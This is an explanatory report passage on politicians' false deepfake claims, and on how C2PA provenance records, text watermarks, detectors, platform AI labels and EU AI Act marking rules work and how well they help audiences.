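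Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a clear benefit to politicians from falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. Participants were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Participants rated the politicians' leadership ability 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim than after the apology, a difference of about one standard deviation.

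The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compared the denial with different things:

| Form of the evidence | Denial compared with silence | Denial compared with an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Written report | Schiff and colleagues: support up 0.17 to 0.21 SD | Schiff and colleagues: support up 0.10 SD |
| Genuine video | Schiff and colleagues: no clear gain in three of four tests, up 0.14 SD in the other | Grohmann and colleagues: rated leadership ability up about 1 SD |

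An apology for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, so the 1.2-point gap could reflect a benefit from lying, a penalty for confessing, or both. The two effects can't be measured separately without a group that saw no reply. Grohmann and colleagues asked people how far they thought the video was technically manipulated, and those who read the deepfake claim suspected this more. But the researchers estimate that this suspicion accounted for only 0.20 points of the gap. That leaves about a point for other causes, and a penalty for confessing is an obvious candidate. The estimate is rough because it relies on a single question about manipulation and on a correlation between suspicion and leadership ratings. The apology may also have reduced suspicion by confirming that the video was real.

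The experiments on written reports give some reason to doubt that apologies always hurt politicians, because denial beat an apology by less than it had beaten silence in the other experiments. But an apology for an offensive remark can show good character, while admitting to drunkenness gives a direct reason to doubt someone's competence, which is close to what the German study measured. Its participants also knew little about the politicians and couldn't vote for them. The small sample makes the exact size of the gap uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The data are also nearly three years old, and AI video has improved since then, so a false claim of a deepfake may sound more plausible now.

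It is also unclear how much of the dividend comes from AI. In an experiment by Schiff and colleagues, calling a written report misinformation worked slightly better than simply denying it, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Politicians denied scandals long before AI-generated video existed, and plain denials may always have worked about this well. Or they may work better now because people are unsure what to believe, but the experiment couldn't test that.

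The two studies found little evidence that a single false denial lowers general trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues found no change compared with silence, but trust was 0.12 SD lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology. They suggest that apologies may raise trust by confirming that the reporting was accurate. The German study found no significant difference between a denial and an apology, but it was too small to detect a difference of 0.12 SD. Repeated denials over several years might do more damage than one denial in a survey.

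Fact-checks may cancel the benefit of a false denial. In one of the American experiments, the gain in support disappeared among participants who also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim. But without the fact-check, the gain was only 0.08 SD and barely distinguishable from zero, so there was little to cancel. Participants also saw the fact-check straight after the lie. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), by the same researchers, recommends that fact-checkers examine politicians' denials as well as the original stories, but warns that some people don't look for fact-checks or don't trust the organisations that publish them.

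## Provenance records, watermarks and labels, and whether they help

Provenance records, watermarks and AI labels can reach people along with the content, whereas a fact-check usually arrives after a false claim has spread. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file about its origin and editing history. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content that software can detect. An AI label is a visible notice that AI made or helped make the content.

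### How a provenance record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group known as C2PA. Apps that support the standard show the records to users as Content Credentials. For a press photograph, the process works like this:

1. The camera writes statements about the photo, called assertions, such as the time, the place and the device. An AI image generator would state at this step that AI made the picture.
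2. The camera calculates a hash, a short code derived from the picture's content, and adds it to the record. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash.
3. The camera signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use a matching public key to check the signature.
4. A picture editor crops the photo in a program that supports the standard. The program adds a new record that describes the crop, includes the earlier record and carries a new hash and signature.
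5. A reader's app recalculates the hash, checks the latest signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

A second list covers trusted services that certify when a signature was made (C2PA, 2025). The certified time lets an app confirm years later that the signer's credentials were valid that day.

If every check succeeds, the reader knows who signed the record, what the signer recorded, and that nobody has changed the file since. The signer is normally the camera or program rather than a named person, because the core standard leaves human identity to optional extensions. The record doesn't show whether the scene is true, since a photo of a staged event can have a valid record. C2PA acknowledges this limit, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, describes the records as "provenance signals, not proof of authenticity".

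A failed check is weak evidence of deception. If someone crops a signed photo in a program that doesn't support the standard, the photo no longer matches its recorded hash, even though it isn't misleading. A missing record is even weaker evidence, since attaching one is optional. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

Records also go missing because platforms remove them. *The Washington Post* tested this in 2025 by uploading a video from OpenAI's generator Sora to several platforms. According to the AI Incident Database, none kept the record, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, in a description viewers had to click to see. Once a platform removes the record, a genuine photo is no better documented than a fake. C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the record online and find it again with a watermark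 or a fingerprint of the picture. This helps only if someone stored a copy and the reader's app looks for it.

Provenance records could still weaken the liar's dividend. If a politician falsely calls a real video a deepfake, a journalist can ask the person who filmed it for the original file, with its record intact. But if the version in people's feeds has lost its record, the public may have to take the journalist's word for what the original's record shows.

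### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when a platform strips the attached record. It is especially useful for text, which people copy and paste without the original file. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described an influential method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to sort the possible words at random into "green" and "red" groups. It then makes the model slightly more likely to pick a green word. The groups change from word to word, so a reader sees no pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green words.

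Suppose half of all words are green by chance. A 200-word text without a watermark should then contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7. If a text that long contains 130, its score is (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2. A text without the watermark would score that high less than once in 50,000 times.

Short texts are harder. If a 40-word post has the same proportion of green words, 26 out of 40, its score is only 1.9, and about one unmarked post in 25 would do as well by luck. The EU's code of practice on marking sets a threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, for text watermarks, according to Uuk (2026) in *The Watermarking Era*. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

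The push towards green words slightly changes what the model writes. The law firm ArentFox Schiff objects in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. A newer method, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, largely avoids this problem. A language model normally uses a random number to choose among plausible next words. SynthID-Text calculates that number from the key and the preceding words, so the choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the company uses a version of this method and cites a Google DeepMind test in which users of the Gemini chatbot rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally.

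Either kind of watermark can be embedded only where more than one next word would be suitable. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so that word can't carry any of the signal. News copy full of names, dates and figures therefore tends to carry a weaker watermark than a short story of the same length.

A text watermark also reveals little about how someone used the AI. If a reporter writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English version carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word, so the watermark alone can't distinguish it from a story that AI invented. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that even proofreading can sometimes trigger detection.

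By late 2026, several of the largest AI companies were marking at least some of their output. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company began attaching C2PA records to images in 2024. OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and in October it announced an expansion to text in the EU. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google uses SynthID in Gemini. Anthropic said in August that its future models would watermark text and that Claude would attach C2PA records to supported image files.

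Reports conflict on whether Meta uses C2PA provenance records. The publication Indicator found in March 2026 that Meta's AI tool didn't seem to attach them, but in August InfoQ listed Meta among the companies using them. Meta may have started in between. Provenance records, watermarks and labels can all be lost or removed, and people who set out to deceive can use AI tools that add none of them.

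Detectors have no key or record to check, so they guess from the content alone, using signs such as phrases that AI models overuse. They can flag genuine material, as one did with the Netanyahu videos. Where fakes are rare, even a good detector's flags are often wrong. If a detector catches 90% of synthetic videos and wrongly flags 2% of real ones, then in a feed where 5 in 100 videos are synthetic, it flags 4.5 synthetic videos and 1.9 real ones per 100, so about 30% of its flags are wrong. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal when the platform labels human work as AI.

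### How often platforms label synthetic posts

Auditors can upload synthetic items and see which ones get a label. Indicator did this on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in autumn 2025 and again in March 2026. Every platform except Instagram improved between the two audits.

Other auditors look for synthetic posts that are already circulating. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined top search results on TikTok and Instagram in 2025. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* covers only posts that contained misinformation.

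For *Drowning in AI Slop*, the broadest recent audit, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded the output of ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They also collected 10,722 posts by searching for AI-related terms and for topics that EU law treats as risky, such as elections and public health, and had experts examine 500 of the posts.

| Audit | What the auditors checked | Share with an AI label |
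|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, 2025 | Synthetic posts in TikTok search results | About half |
| AI Forensics, 2025 | 13 synthetic posts in Instagram search results | 23% |
| Indicator, autumn 2025 | 516 uploads to five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 synthetic items, posted to the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
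| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Uploads carrying standard marks, four platforms | 61% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Deepfakes that experts identified | 33% |
| Science Feedback | Misinformation posts with AI images or video | 16.5% |

The 61% from Rijsbosch and colleagues comes from uploads that all carried standard marks, so the platforms missed about four in ten even when there were marks to read. The 33% comes from deepfakes already in circulation, which may have been made with tools that add no marks or may have lost their marks along the way. The 33% is therefore closer to what audiences see, at least for deepfakes on the topics the researchers searched for. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The figure also excludes any deepfake good enough to fool the experts.

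Some failures have a simple technical cause and should be easy to fix. Meta's AI tool writes its notice in a standard metadata field, and Instagram recognised some of the resulting images. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't, apparently because they don't read that field, according to the IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also found that all four platforms now apply labels automatically, and that the platforms' share of all labels had grown since earlier audits. In August 2025, an AI Forensics study of TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI content had found that creators labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok labelled 1%.

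Partial labelling can mislead people about the posts without labels. Suppose a feed has 1,000 posts, of which 200 are synthetic, and the platform labels 30% of synthetic posts and never mislabels a genuine one. It labels 60 posts, and 140 of the 940 unlabelled posts (15%) are synthetic. Before the platform introduced labels, a user who assumed every post was genuine would have been wrong 20% of the time. A user who now assumes every unlabelled post is genuine is still wrong 15% of the time, and may feel much surer. If the platform labelled 61% of synthetic posts, the error rate would fall to 9%.

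### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that entered the market from that date. An amendment gave older systems until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

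Since 2 August, organisations and professionals who use AI to make a deepfake have also had to tell the audience that it is AI-generated. The same applies to AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. News organisations can use their existing editorial procedures to meet this exception, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A newspaper can therefore publish an article written largely by AI without a label if an editor checks it and takes responsibility for it.

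The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply and includes an optional EU icon for labels. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to Anthropic.

The law leaves a gap on social media. The duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, which may describe a large share of users. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists prominent labels among the measures the largest platforms can take against serious risks, but doesn't make labels compulsory. So a private person can make a deepfake with a tool that marks it properly and post it without a notice. Viewers will then see a label only if the platform reads the mark. All the audits dated above came out before the December deadline, so they can't show whether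 the full marking duty has helped.

### What labels do to audiences

A label can lower trust in an item without helping people tell true from false. In a 2024 study, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them. The label had this effect on both true and false headlines, even when humans had written them. Altay and Gilardi attributed the effect to people taking the label to mean that AI had produced the whole item without human supervision.

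In an earlier American experiment, reported in *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon (2023) showed 1,483 people one of three AI-written articles, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Those who saw an AI label trusted the news less, although they didn't judge the article less accurate or less fair. The drop in trust was concentrated among people who already trusted news and knew more about how journalists work. Adding a list of the article's sources largely removed it.

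The amount of detail in a notice about AI use may also affect trust. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, had 40 people read articles that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written from real news reports. Some carried a one-line notice about AI use, and some carried a longer one that also listed what the AI had done, confirmed that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed notice, yet about two thirds of participants said they preferred it.

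With 40 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect of the one-line notice. Everyone also read their first four articles without a notice, so some of the later change may have come from that order.

Both kinds of notice made people more likely to check an article's source, and the detailed one had the larger effect. Prajod and colleagues chose source-checking as a sign of lower trust, but in interviews participants mostly said they checked because the topic interested them. Checking sources is also what a careful reader ought to do. Neither this study nor Toff and Simon's compared true items with false ones, so they can't show whether people got better at telling them apart.

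Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labels made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label, which is a risk when only some AI content is labelled. They also cite studies in which people engaged less with labelled posts, which gives creators a reason not to disclose AI use. The Austrian experiment with the von der Leyen deepfake suggests that labelling a deepfake may not undo its effect.

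Provenance records give people more information than a plain AI label, and there is some evidence that they help people tell honest media from deceptive media. In 2023, Kevin Feng and colleagues gave 595 social media users access to provenance records in a simulated feed. The records often led people to doubt deceptive images and videos, especially when they showed that someone had combined several pictures into one. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest material. Cropping an honest photo in a program that doesn't support provenance records can make its record invalid, so apps that display these records need to explain that a failed check doesn't mean the photo is fake.
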